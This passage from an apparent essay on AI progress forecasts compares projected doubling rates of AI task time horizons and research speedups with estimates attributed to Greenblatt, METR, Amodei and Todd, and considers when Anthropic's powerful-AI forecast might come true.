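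On the path he described, time horizons would have to double in less than a month, even before AI had doubled the pace of research. He expected them to double about every five and a half months, so he thought the forecast was unlikely to come true. If they doubled every month, the 16-hour horizon of spring 2026 would grow to about 4,000 hours by December, or two years of full-time work. Naam's figures for real research tasks are far lower.

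Greenblatt's own forecasts were too cautious in another respect. Zvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, less than METR later estimated for Anthropic. He can still be right about early 2027, because Anthropic can be moving faster than he expected and still be far from its own target.

By February 2026, Amodei had softened the claim to an even chance of powerful AI within one to three years. Todd suggests a rule of thumb that what AI company leaders say will happen in six months has tended to take six to 18 months. Scaling the timeline of Anthropic's original forecast by the same factor of one to three gives a range from early 2027 to late 2030, although Todd's rule is based on predictions over much shorter periods.
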